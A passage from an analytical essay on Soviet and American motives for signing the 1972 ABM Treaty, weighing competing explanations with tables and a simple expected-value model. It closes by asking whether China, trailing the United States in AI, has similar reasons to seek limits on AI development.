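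Lamb and Grego are critics of the program, and much of what they describe is a forecast. They mainly argue that rivals respond to what a defense might become as well as to what it can do now. The Soviet officials who prepared for Reykjavik in 1986 did this when they planned against an American system they did not expect before 2010.

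## Which other explanations fit the same evidence?

The Soviet Union could have wanted to limit American missile defenses without expecting to lose a race to build them. Soviet leaders may have decided that mutual vulnerability kept the peace, or they may have wanted to keep building missiles without American interceptors in the way. They may have wanted the status and trade that came with an agreement between equals. Or the two superpowers may have shared an interest in staying ahead of China and all other countries. Each of these explanations fits part of the evidence. Acceptance of mutual vulnerability is the hardest to distinguish from fear of losing, and both can be true, because a country that cannot win a missile-defense race has good reason to prefer that neither side has a defense.

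### Accepting mutual vulnerability

Raymond Garthoff, a former executive secretary of the American delegation, argued in 1978 that Soviet leaders had come to accept mutual deterrence. On this view, Moscow signed because it agreed with the argument McNamara had made at Glassboro, and would have had reason to sign even if Soviet radars had been as good as American ones.

People who hold this view usually give scientists much of the credit. Soviet and Western scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, private gatherings on nuclear weapons and world affairs. According to Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), Americans told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defenses would fail against a determined enemy and would set off a race between offense and defense, and they proposed a treaty. Von Hippel, a physicist, writes that Lev Artsimovich, who ran the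 Soviet fusion program, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences under Keldysh, later helped persuade their government.

The best document for this account dates from September 1972, four months after the signing, so Reagan's program cannot have influenced it. It is a draft report to the Academy's presidium on fifteen years of Pugwash, which Evangelista (2023) quotes from Millionshchikov's papers in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. The report lists the ABM Treaty among the agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals, along with the test-ban treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the interim agreement on missiles. Millionshchikov was describing the value of a movement he belonged to, and his claim covers nearly every arms treaty of the period, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

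A group of Soviet scientists told a similar story in a 1983 letter to the Federation of American Scientists. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, they recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists that missile defenses would be futile and counterproductive. But they dated those conversations to the late 1960s, not 1964. They also wanted American scientists to oppose SDI, so they had a motive to remind the Americans of their own argument. Von Hippel chaired the federation when the letter arrived, so both accounts reach us through him.

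Soviet scientists could get a weapons program stopped on technical grounds. Evgeny Velikhov, who later led the Soviet study of SDI, wrote in Physics Today that Artsimovich led the opposition to beam weapons. Yuli Khariton, a leading figure in the nuclear weapons program, insisted on giving the government an honest critique, and the government stopped the work at about the time of the treaty. (Podvig dates the end of the Terra-3 laser program to 1978, so Velikhov either meant different work or misremembered the date.) The difficulties Velikhov describes were technical, so they would have shown the government that such weapons were futile, but not that they endangered peace.

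The dates also count against the idea that persuasion alone led the Soviet Union to accept limits. Kosygin already understood the argument in February 1967 and still rejected limits, so something else must have changed by 1969.

The main objection comes from Soviet military doctrine. Ermarth, in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* (1978), argued that Soviet planners still wanted forces that could help the country survive a nuclear war and defeat its main enemy. American intelligence analysts had reached a similar view a year earlier, in a memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *The Soviet Perspective on SALT*. They called the idea of working out fair agreements to stabilize mutual vulnerability "alien to the Soviet political mind." They thought Moscow wanted to limit weapons only where open competition would hurt it or achieve nothing.

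This objection applies more strongly to Soviet generals than to Brezhnev. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) discusses a book by the political scientist Brendan Green, who asks why the superpowers kept racing in the 1970s if each could already destroy the other. He argues that leaders thought the balance was delicate enough for an advantage to be worth having. In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, Perkovich (2021) replies that the theory of mutual vulnerability is a claim that competition should wane, not a prediction that it will. He argues that military organizations exist to look for ways to win and that somebody else has to restrain them. Both writers focus mainly on Washington, but the 1969 dispute between Keldysh and Defense Minister Grechko shows that the same division existed in Moscow.

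There is fairly good evidence that some influential Soviet scientists thought mutual vulnerability was better than a race. The evidence that Brezhnev agreed is much weaker and depends largely on how much he listened to Keldysh.

### Room for more missiles

Moscow may also have wanted the treaty because it left Soviet missiles facing almost no defense while Moscow went on modernizing them. According to the University of Virginia Press, some American officials also preferred to settle missile defense first, but because they expected neither side to feel much pressure to add missiles once both had given up large defenses.

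That expectation turned out to be wrong. The interim agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,056 for the United States, according to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), but it did not limit warheads. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Soviet modernization in the following years centered on a large increase in the warheads on land-based missiles. The 1977 memorandum also supports this explanation. Its analysts thought Soviet leaders saw the interim agreement as approval of their advantage in heavy missiles. In exchange, Moscow had temporarily stopped insisting that the talks cover American nuclear weapons stationed within reach of the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, later warned of Soviet strategic superiority. According to his *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, the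 delegation had wanted equality in both fact and appearance.

But the treaty did less for the Soviet build-up than this explanation suggests. In the earlier example, 1,500 single-warhead Soviet missiles faced Sentinel's 672 interceptors, and each interceptor had an even chance of working. In a full attack, the interceptors would stop 336 warheads, while the 200 interceptors that the treaty allowed would stop 100. The treaty would therefore let about 236 more warheads through. Moscow could have achieved the same result by building 236 more missiles, which would have cost about $4 billion at the Pentagon's 1964 price for a Soviet ICBM. That is a real saving, but the Soviet Union added about 500 ICBMs during the talks anyway, and 236 warheads would have made little difference to the 6,000 strategic warheads it had by 1980.

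An American missile defense matters much more if a US first strike has already destroyed most of the Soviet missiles. A Soviet government worried about that is worried about American technology, so this explanation also depends on fear.

A government that wanted only the freedom to build missiles did not need a treaty. The wish for that freedom explains why Moscow kept MIRVs out of the agreements, but not why it was willing to freeze its ICBM launchers in order to limit American interceptors. Nor does it explain why Kosygin complained in 1967 that the Americans seemed to be offering an agreement on defenses alone. If Moscow had wanted only to keep building missiles, it should have welcomed such an agreement.

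The build-up after 1972 is also weak evidence that the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty mainly to clear the way for its own missiles. The United States built up too, and nobody concludes from this that Nixon signed for that reason. *The SALT Process* (1979), an article by a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, quotes the Pentagon official William Perry as saying that each side had added about 3,000 warheads.

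### Standing and trade

Soviet leaders also wanted the United States to treat their country as an equal. Cameron quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks Moscow became interested in talks in order to turn its growing power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige." The American analysts of 1977 listed the Soviet Union's "co-equal superpower status" first among the benefits Moscow thought it could get from the talks even without an agreement.

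The timing supports the explanation that the Soviet Union wanted to be recognized as an equal. In 1967 the United States still had a large lead in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority official. By the time the talks opened, the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States. Soviet negotiators then insisted on equal numbers of defended sites, even though an unequal offer would also have stopped most of Safeguard, the American missile-defense system.

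A treaty between equals could also bring Moscow benefits beyond missile defense. ChinaTalk's interview *The Soviet Cold War Machine* describes Brezhnev as feeling out of his depth in foreign policy and wanting to improve his standing as the leader of a communist superpower. The arms talks ran alongside agreements on Berlin and Germany's postwar borders, which mattered at least as much to Moscow as missile defense. Trade with the West was also growing. Wolfe (1970) told a Senate subcommittee, in *Impact of Economic and Technological Issues on the Soviet Approach to SALT*, that consumers, the military and economic growth were competing for Soviet resources. He conjectured that this pressure had helped push Moscow into the talks.

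Wolfe thought signs of uneven economic performance had multiplied since late 1969, but Moscow had already offered to revive the talks in January 1969. Economic trouble may have made Soviet negotiators more flexible in 1971, but it is less likely to explain why their government first changed its mind.

The larger weakness is that a wish for equality could have led to many different agreements. A broad treaty on offensive weapons would have shown that the two countries were equals at least as well as a treaty on interceptors, yet in December 1970 Moscow asked for the narrower one. A search for prestige also doesn't always lead to arms control. According to the ChinaTalk interview, Brezhnev's concern for his standing made him extend aid to Vietnam, which made relations with Washington harder.

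The Soviet desire for equality helps explain why the agreement was a formal treaty with matching numbers for both sides. Moscow could have wanted equality and also feared falling behind. Tigay, in his survey of historians, cites Nicolai Petro, who argued that the talks both headed off a new missile-defense race and gave Moscow recognition as an equal.

### A common interest against everyone else

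Cameron argues more broadly that historians have paid too much attention to strategic stability and too little to the dangers that the two superpowers saw in the rest of the world. In his account, American leaders used arms control to contain challenges to the dominance of both countries, and gradually found that Moscow shared many of their worries. The 1963 test ban helped to keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to keep smaller countries from getting them. The 1972 agreements came when Americans and their allies were tiring of the costs of the Cold War.

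China was the obvious worry for both the United States and the Soviet Union. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. Smith reported that in April 1970 Semenov wanted measures to make war less likely if a third country tried to provoke one. In June, Kissinger told Dobrynin that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement meant keeping defenses only against attacks by third countries. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* records that Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China" beside it. Kissinger's office later noted that the Moscow system gave the Soviet Union some protection against China, Britain and France.

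Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The only concrete measure Semenov mentioned was a geographic limit on submarine patrols, which has no clear connection to China. Most of Cameron's evidence concerns American motives. In discussing Moscow's reasons for the 1972 agreements, he cites Zubok on prestige and calls missile defense the area of greatest Soviet concern. Both points support other explanations.

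The most serious objection to the idea that the superpowers mainly wanted to stay ahead of China is that the treaty helped the smaller nuclear powers. Suppose China has 20 missiles that can reach the United States. Sentinel could fire more than 30 interceptors at each one, and if each interceptor had an even chance of hitting, it would almost certainly stop them all. Under the treaty, the same 20 missiles could reach nearly any American city unopposed. Nixon and Kissinger understood this. The National Security Archive points out that they had wanted Safeguard partly to stop small attacks from countries such as China. Two governments with that main aim would have agreed to let each other build thin national defenses. Washington was also seeking better relations with China by the spring of 1971, and Nixon visited Beijing three months before he signed the treaty in Moscow.

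The evidence better supports a weaker version of the explanation. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its own system, which offered Moscow some protection against a small attack, and that made a limited treaty more attractive than a complete ban.

### Six observations

The table compares the five explanations with six things Moscow did. "Yes" means the explanation fits the action, "partly" means it fits only with an extra assumption, and "no" means it fits poorly.

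| Observation | Fear of losing | Mutual vulnerability | Room for missiles | Equality and trade | Joint interest | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected limits, 1964–67 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reversed its position, 1968–70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proposed a deal on missile defense alone, 1970 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Accepted agreements without MIRV limits | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Somewhat |
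| Continued missile-defense research | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Continued its missile build-up | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Barely |

The reversal is the most dramatic of these events but the least useful for choosing among the explanations. Between 1967 and 1970, the United States announced Sentinel and tested MIRVs, the Soviet Union caught up in ICBMs, the two governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Soviet quarrel with China turned violent. Each explanation includes at least one of these changes as a possible cause of the reversal.

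Fear of losing and acceptance of vulnerability can explain the early Soviet rejection of talks on missile defense only by assuming that Soviet views changed after Glassboro. The rejection is harder to reconcile with the joint-interest explanation, because the common interest already existed. According to Cameron, the superpowers had settled their main dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty by late 1966 because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Six months later, at Glassboro, Kosygin still would not set a date for the missile-defense talks.

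In April 1970 Moscow proposed a ban on producing MIRVs but not on testing them, a position Semenov defended in a statement published by the National Security Archive. That proposal fits a government that wanted equality or room for its own program. A government that valued mutual vulnerability for its own sake should have pressed harder for a full ban, because accurate MIRVs threatened mutual vulnerability as much as interceptors did. But the Americans never offered a ban that Moscow could easily accept, so its failure to press harder is only weak evidence against the mutual-vulnerability explanation.

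Continued Soviet research on missile defense fits almost any explanation for signing the treaty. The State Department's *Soviet Strategic Defenses*, an intelligence estimate from late 1972, described two new systems under development at Sary Shagan. The analysts thought the first sites for one of them could be working about a year after construction began, although wide deployment might take five years or more. A country that feared losing the race would want to catch up under cover of the treaty, but one that had accepted its vulnerability to missiles might still continue research in case the other side withdrew. The United States also continued its research.

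Fear of losing and acceptance of mutual vulnerability have similar entries in the table, differing only on continued research and the continued missile build-up. Those two facts barely help distinguish the explanations, and more facts of the same kind will probably not tell them apart.

### Why a side that cannot win may prefer vulnerability

A Soviet leader might most want a working Soviet defense and no American one. His second choice would be for neither country to have a defense, and the worst outcome would be for only the United States to have one. If he thinks his engineers have a good chance of getting ahead, he may gamble on a race. If he thinks that chance is close to zero, a race can bring him only the worst outcome or an expensive stalemate that leaves both countries as exposed as before. He will then want a treaty, and he can honestly say that mutual vulnerability is better than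 a race. He ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, and only his estimate of the odds differs.

The 1977 memorandum attributes both attitudes to Soviet leaders. Its analysts wrote that these leaders still feared superior American technology and industrial capacity in an unlimited arms race. The analysts also thought that both sides wanted to preserve deterrence, and they named the American missile-defense program as the main example of Moscow using the talks to stop a weapon that could upset the balance.

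The belief that missile defense can never work for anyone conflicts with fear of losing the race, because someone who holds it has no reason to fear an American system. The Soviet physicists' letter of 1983 came close to that position when it called defenses futile. The estimate of late 1972 similarly interpreted the signing of the treaty as Soviet recognition that defenses had not kept up with offensive weapons. A Soviet leader could have accepted that judgment even if he thought his engineers were as good as the Americans, because it compares defense with offense rather than Soviet interceptors with American ones.

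A leader who accepts vulnerability only because he is behind should lose interest in the treaty once he gets ahead, while one who thinks vulnerability keeps the peace should stay. After 1972, the Soviet Union never had the lead in missile defense that would have tested this. It defended mutual vulnerability again in the 1980s, when it was again behind. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the United States estimated that 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads in 1980 were on land-based missiles, which American MIRVs could threaten, compared with 24 percent of American warheads. Moscow wanted limits on advanced offensive and defensive weapons because they would offset American advantages and preserve its ability to retaliate. Both countries' ideas about stability tended to follow their own strengths, and American officials came to describe Soviet heavy missiles as a danger to stability while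 playing down the accuracy of their own.

The closest thing to a test came in 1967, five years before the treaty. Kosygin understood how one side's defenses could provoke the other, but he also believed that the Soviet Union was doing more work on missile defense than the United States, and he refused to negotiate. His refusal suggests that Soviet acceptance of vulnerability depended on how the race was going, although the American lead in offensive missiles gave him another reason to refuse.

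## How does a treaty protect the weaker side, and why did the stronger side sign?

A treaty protects the weaker side by stopping a race that it would probably lose. The stronger side gives up a race it would probably win, so it needs its own reason to sign. In 1969 the United States had better radars and interceptors than the Soviet Union, but half the Senate voted against deploying them. Pentagon officials who had opposed tight limits on missile defense then began to support them. The Senate's resistance also weakens the case that Moscow signed because it feared losing, since a defense that Congress would not fund was less of a threat.

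### The hedge in numbers

A hedge gives up possible gains in order to limit a possible large loss. Suppose a government has to choose between a missile-defense race and a treaty that rules one out. Let *r* be its own chance of building an effective defense, *G* what it would gain from one, *q* its rival's chance, *L* what it would lose if the rival succeeded, and *C* the cost of racing. Racing is then worth

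*rG* − *qL* − *C*.

The treaty is worth about zero, minus an allowance for the risk that the rival cheats. The government should sign if racing is worth less than the treaty. The table uses invented numbers, with *G* and *L* both set at 100 and *C* at 20.

| | Own chance (*r*) | Rival's chance (*q*) | Value of racing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 − 40 − 20 = −50 | Sign |
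| Stronger side | 0.4 | 0.1 | 40 − 10 − 20 = +10 | Refuse |
| Stronger side, if its legislature will not pay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 − 10 − 20 = −20 | Sign |

By signing, the weaker side gives up its own one-in-ten chance of success and no longer faces its rival's four-in-ten chance. In the third row, the stronger side's engineers are as good as before, but they probably won't get the money to build what they can design.

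When *G* and *L* are equal, a side prefers the treaty if its lead, *r* − *q*, is smaller than *C*/*G*, which is 0.2 here. The weaker side always meets that condition, so the treaty depends on the stronger side. The stronger side will sign if its lead shrinks enough or the race becomes expensive enough. It may also sign if it fears losing more than it values winning. If *L* were 200 for the stronger side, racing would be worth 40 − 20 − 20 = 0, and it would have no reason to refuse.

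The formula leaves out the option of neither racing nor signing. If the weaker side takes this option, its loss is only the rival's chance of success, or 40, compared with 50 if it races. A country that is behind may therefore stop building and still want a treaty, much as Moscow cut back its own system in 1967–68 and then agreed to talks.

The weaker side could also build more missiles to get through the rival's defense. If missiles costing 15 would cut its loss from 100 to 25, its total expected loss without a treaty would be 15 + 10 = 25, and the treaty would be worth 25 to it instead of 40. The weaker side therefore needs a treaty less when extra missiles are cheaper.

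Nothing in the formula forces the stronger side to keep its word. A new defense takes years to build, and the weaker side's main protection is that it can add missiles in that time.

### Two officials who expected to win

At the start of the Nixon administration, the Pentagon's view was close to the second row. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, writes that Defense Secretary Laird and his deputy, David Packard, a co-founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, believed American precision manufacturing, electronics and digital computing would eventually produce a missile defense far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. Many people in the defense establishment saw Safeguard as a first step toward such a defense.

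The White House also expected a ban to help Moscow more than Washington. According to Spinardi, Kissinger told Nixon on 23 May 1969 that a complete ban on ABM systems "would appear to be much more in the Soviet interest than ours". He based this on studies of how a nuclear war would turn out with different forces on each side.

Laird and Packard were confident about what American industry could do in the long run, but Packard was much less sure about the system at hand. According to the National Security Council (1969) minutes for 5 March, he saw "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead". Two weeks earlier, according to the State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*, Laird had said that the United States could not move toward defending its cities.

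Their doubts were well founded. Safeguard inherited its main radar from Sentinel, which the Johnson administration had designed to stop a few Chinese missiles. Each site had only one such radar to guide its interceptors. The Army had asked for two per site, so that one explosion could not blind or destroy a whole site, but did not get them.

At the end of 1969 the Pentagon estimated that if 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads arrived, four Safeguard sites would leave 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles intact, but that about 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the defense. In an Army analysis, the first two sites would save only 20 missiles from an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned the White House that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its military missions.

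The Americans' chance of success was low with Safeguard but possibly much higher with a successor that had smaller, cheaper and more numerous radars. Developing that successor required Congress to keep paying for years.

### The fight in the Senate

Congress had been the main supporter of missile defense in the 1960s, repeatedly voting ABM funds that the administration declined to spend. That changed when the Army began choosing sites for Sentinel. Ten of the fifteen sites were in major urban areas, and opponents called them "megaton magnets" that would draw Soviet warheads toward the people living nearby. Laird halted Sentinel on 6 February 1969, and five weeks later Nixon announced Safeguard, with most of the sites moved away from cities.

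The move did not win over the Senate. On 10 March an adviser told Nixon that even the modified plan would lose by 58 votes to 42. Congressional committees had customarily relied on government experts, but that month they had begun hearing from outside scientists. Many of these scientists, including all of the former presidential science advisers, opposed the system. In a memorandum headed "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM", Kissinger sent a colleague the names of more scientists who probably favored missile defense.

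Nixon lobbied senators himself. Nitze and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson ran an outside campaign for Safeguard, with help from three graduate students. Two of them, Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz, later became prominent defense officials, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved the program.

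That vote covered only the first phase, two sites protecting missile fields in North Dakota and Montana. In 1970 Congress approved a third site in Missouri and preparatory work on a fourth in Wyoming, both also at missile fields. It rejected preparatory work on the other sites the administration had requested, which were mainly meant to protect people and government and could have grown into a national defense.

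### How Congress changed the Pentagon's mind

In the first half of 1969, Laird and Packard wanted any arms agreement to allow all twelve Safeguard sites. Maurer traces how that position changed along with their expectations about Congress.

| Period | What Laird and Packard expected Congress to fund | What they wanted from the talks |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1969 | Up to twelve sites | Room for all twelve |
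| Autumn 1969 | Two sites | Low limits for both countries |
| Mid-1970 to 1971 | Four sites, all at missile fields | Four American sites for each Soviet one |

By the autumn of 1969 Pentagon officials no longer expected to get twelve missile-defense sites in the near future, and they feared that the Soviet Union would build freely while Congress held the United States back. A strict agreement would limit Moscow to roughly what American senators would let the United States build. For once the Pentagon wanted much the same thing as the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which opposed missile defenses because they thought them dangerous. In April 1970 the American delegation offered low limits, and Moscow accepted the idea almost at once.

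Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. The Senate debate that summer suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended only missile fields. The Pentagon then pressed for the four-to-one ratio that Moscow found absurd. By late 1971 it wanted to put short-range interceptors beside every silo, thousands in all, with hundreds of radars, while the Soviet Union would keep only its Moscow site. Nixon and Kissinger refused to go that far because they had concluded that Moscow would accept only equality.

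Laird and Packard's demands for Safeguard sites followed the Senate's mood more closely than the test results. Technical doubts could also explain the Pentagon's shift in 1969, since the Army and the president's science advisers were questioning Safeguard that autumn. But those doubts had grown by the summer of 1970, when Laird and Packard asked for more sites again.

The Pentagon's budget requests fit this account less well. At the end of 1969, after Laird and Packard had supposedly given up on twelve sites, their department's review proposed finishing all twelve by October 1977. A Defense Department memorandum on the 1973 budget still included the option of twelve. Laird and Packard may have been asking for more than they expected to get, and they also had to satisfy Nixon, who wanted the sites that would protect people.

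Packard still held this view in January 1971. According to minutes published by the Office of the Historian, he told Nixon that he would recommend going ahead with the original twelve-site plan if it were not for the arms talks. "If Congress allowed," Nixon replied. By then the government was building sites at missile fields while offering Moscow a treaty that would allow a site only at Washington, where it was building nothing. Kissinger called the April 1970 offer a "first-class blunder".

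The treaty also appealed to an administration that could not get its own defense funded. In the third row of the first table, the stronger side does better by staying out of the race, but its rival still has a one-in-ten chance of success, which gives the stronger side an expected loss of 10. American officials probably put the Soviet chance much higher, since some of them estimated that the Soviet Union would build thousands of interceptors. If they put it at 0.3, the expected loss from staying out would be 30, and a treaty that removed the danger would be well worth signing. Those fears were probably exaggerated, given how little the Soviet Union had built, but exaggerated fears on either side make a treaty easier to reach.

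### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he wanted Safeguard so he could trade it. Soon after announcing the system, he told Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, that he needed it "as a bargaining chip with the Russians". In the formula, such a program raises Moscow's estimate of *q*, so Moscow will concede more to get a treaty.

Spinardi found no conclusive evidence in Nixon's archives about whether he wanted missile defense only as a bargaining chip, but doubts that he did. Nixon kept pushing to defend the population, which was the hardest part to get through Congress. If he had wanted only something to trade, he could have asked for sites to defend missile fields, which would have been easier to get approved.

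A bargaining chip also has to be both credible and easy to give up, and those requirements conflict. Gerard Smith told the January 1971 meeting that if construction went beyond three sites, Moscow would doubt that the United States would ever tear them down. Nitze worried instead that Congress might cut off Safeguard after the first phase of an agreement, leaving nothing to trade for limits on heavy Soviet missiles in the second. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he also thought the Soviet side followed American politics closely and adjusted its tactics accordingly.

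### Did Washington steer the race toward its strengths?

Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that the United States used arms control to compete with the Soviet Union. In his account, the ABM Treaty kept Moscow from pulling ahead while Congress would not pay for missile defense, and it gave American technology time to mature. Officials who wanted stability and officials who wanted an advantage could both support the treaty, because it set limits immediately and left the chance of a better defense later.

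The treaty's terms partly support him. The treaty let the United States keep testing in the Pacific and run one silo-defense site, which Laird and Packard hoped would provide experience. It did not ban laboratory research on new kinds of defense. A complete ban on ABM systems and their testing would have been easier to police, but Pentagon officials accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own tests. Laird told the Senate in June 1972 that the United States would "vigorously pursue a comprehensive ABM technology program" under the treaty.

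Maurer adds that officials in the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff insisted on the withdrawal clause, and that Soviet negotiators thought it unnecessary. Burr's summary of the American records mentions no such objection, so the Soviet side probably did not press it far. But one would expect a weaker side that wanted to tie its rival down to object to the clause.

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Green argues more broadly that from 1969 to 1979 American leaders kept looking for advantages and chose where to compete by judging how well their political system could run a race compared with the Soviet one, which he calls "comparative constitutional fitness". American engineers were good at improving weapons, but presidents had trouble getting Congress to pay for large numbers of them. Washington therefore tried to limit numbers but not quality. For example, it accepted ceilings on missile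 launchers and kept its MIRVs.

The ABM Treaty doesn't fit Green's theory easily, because missile defense depended on radars and computers, where the Americans were strong, and the treaty limited quality as well as numbers by banning space-based and mobile systems. Green calls it a "possible exception" to the meager results of the arms talks. His theory can still explain the treaty if the deciding American weakness was political. The United States could design a better defense than the Soviet Union could, but a nationwide system needed a dozen or more expensive sites, and American leaders, unlike Soviet leaders, had to win a Senate vote to build them.

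*Book Review Roundtable*, introduced by Mahnken, is a debate between Green and three reviewers. One reviewer, Scott Sagan, objects that leaders controlled less than their memoranda suggest. In the 1980s, for instance, officials discovered that Air Force planners had ignored orders to spare Soviet cities in a limited nuclear war. Like Perkovich, Sagan argues that the theory of mutual vulnerability describes how governments ought to behave, so the behavior of American officials cannot refute it.

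Green replies that a theory of how rational governments should act also predicts how they will act, unless something irrational interferes. He thinks the political leaders wanted more competition and that pressure from below usually restrained them. Safeguard fits that description. Nixon wanted twelve sites, half the Senate wanted none, the Army's missile-defense agency preferred a different system, and Bell Laboratories wanted no more missile-defense contracts.

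Perkovich is less convinced that the competition achieved anything. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, but the alert had no effect on Soviet leaders. Perkovich credits the ABM Treaty and the later limits on missiles with helping to avoid a more wasteful race. His objection does not rule out Maurer's account, since officials may have wanted an advantage and ended up with a restraint.

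What happened after 1972 is harder for Maurer to explain. If the treaty was meant to gain time for American technology, the United States used the first years badly and apparently fell well behind the Soviet Union in spending on missile-defense development. Maurer calls the American withdrawal in 2002 the natural culmination of what those who supported the treaty for competitive reasons wanted. But the withdrawal came thirty years after the treaty, and Laird's hope for a better system someday fell well short of a plan.

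The competitive argument also cannot fully explain the treaty, because McNamara was seeking one years before Laird and Packard took office. Green concedes that his own theory only partly explains McNamara's policies. Without competitive officials like Laird and Packard, however, the Nixon administration might have held out for terms that Moscow would not accept.

### What was left for Moscow to fear

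Congress also changed Moscow's calculation. If the chance that the United States would build an effective defense fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the Soviet Union's loss from staying out of the race would fall from 40 to 10. Moscow would still prefer a treaty, but it would have much less reason to make concessions for one.

Soviet officials quoted American press reports of the Senate's opposition during the talks, so they knew about it. The fear-of-losing explanation therefore works only if they discounted Congress or expected it to change its mind. They could plausibly have expected a change, because within a few years Congress had gone from pushing missile defense on reluctant administrations to nearly killing it, and a crisis or a new Soviet missile could have moved it back. If Moscow saw one chance in three that the money would return and restore the American chance to 0.4, the average American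 chance would be 0.2. Moscow's expected loss from staying out would then be 20, half what it was before the Senate turned against missile defense.

A treaty gave Moscow more protection than the Senate's reluctance did, because it would still bind the United States if the Senate changed its mind. But if Moscow mainly feared American technology, it should have been most eager for a treaty in early 1969, when a twelve-site system looked most likely. It did offer to revive the talks that January, but it made its largest concession, a freeze on new ICBM launchers, in early 1971, when a nationwide American defense looked unlikely. That timing suggests that Moscow also wanted other things, including recognition as an equal and a successful summit.

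Later votes in Congress make the American threat look weaker still. According to the National Security Archive, Congress would not fund a site at Washington even though the treaty allowed one, which led the two countries to cut the limit to one site each in 1974. The House voted to shut down the North Dakota site in the autumn of 1975, within days of it becoming fully operational.

Those votes do not prove that Congress would have stopped Safeguard without a treaty. Spinardi notes that even committed supporters found the North Dakota site hard to justify, partly because the treaty ruled out any further sites. Without the treaty, that site would have been the first of several, and some of the senators who voted to close it might have voted to build the next one.

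## Would a country that is behind in AI have the same reasons to seek limits?

China is behind the United States in AI, but it has a weaker reason to accept limits than the Soviet Union had in 1972. Its best models trail by months, while Soviet missile defense trailed by perhaps five to ten years. Chinese companies can also partly catch up by training on American models. Chinese official writing that favors limits cites the danger of the technology and does not mention a fear of losing. China could have a stronger reason to accept limits if American export controls widen the gap, because a country that can no longer copy its rival has more to lose from a race.

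Applying the Soviet case to China is mostly inference. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a Finnish briefing paper, describes a debate over whether nuclear arms control is a useful guide to AI or an irrelevant distraction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of possible US–China pauses in AI development, cites the US–Soviet limits on strategic arms as a precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which partly covers how countries might leave such an agreement, lists President Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among its references. These works treat the history mainly as a general precedent and do not examine whether Beijing shares Brezhnev's motives.

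### How far behind is China?

An AI model is a program that learns from large amounts of data. This process, called training, can use thousands of specialized chips for months. Developers call the most capable models the frontier. Every frontier model from 2023 to mid-2026 came from the United States, according to an index of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test results.

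| Source of the estimate | Chinese lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, about their own models | 3 to 6 months | October 2026 |
| Stanford's AI Index | 2.7 percent in performance | April 2026 |

The Stanford figure comes from Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), and the DeepSeek estimate from The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A gap of 2.7 percent and a gap of seven months can both be true because the leading models often have similar test scores. The estimate in months is more useful for judging a race, since it shows how long the leader has a capability to itself. Neither kind of estimate covers models that companies keep secret and use only in their own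 laboratories.

A seven-month lag would have meant little in missile defense, where the North Dakota site took more than three years after the treaty to become fully operational. It could mean much more in AI if AI systems speed up AI research. If progress became five times faster, seven months would bring as much progress as almost three years at the old pace, so the leader could pull far ahead even if the lag stayed at seven months.

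The gap in computing power is harder to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. That would give it at least a four-to-one lead over China, but the 80 percent is an assumption, not a measurement. Private AI investment also suggests a US lead, since Stanford counted $285.9 billion of it in the United States. China, however, led in research, with 41 percent of the top papers. Its main handicap is probably access to chips, whereas the Soviet Union had no working short-range interceptor.

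### What American controls do to the cost of racing

The US government has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese companies got around the restrictions partly by renting American chips in other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to evade the existing controls, according to the official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

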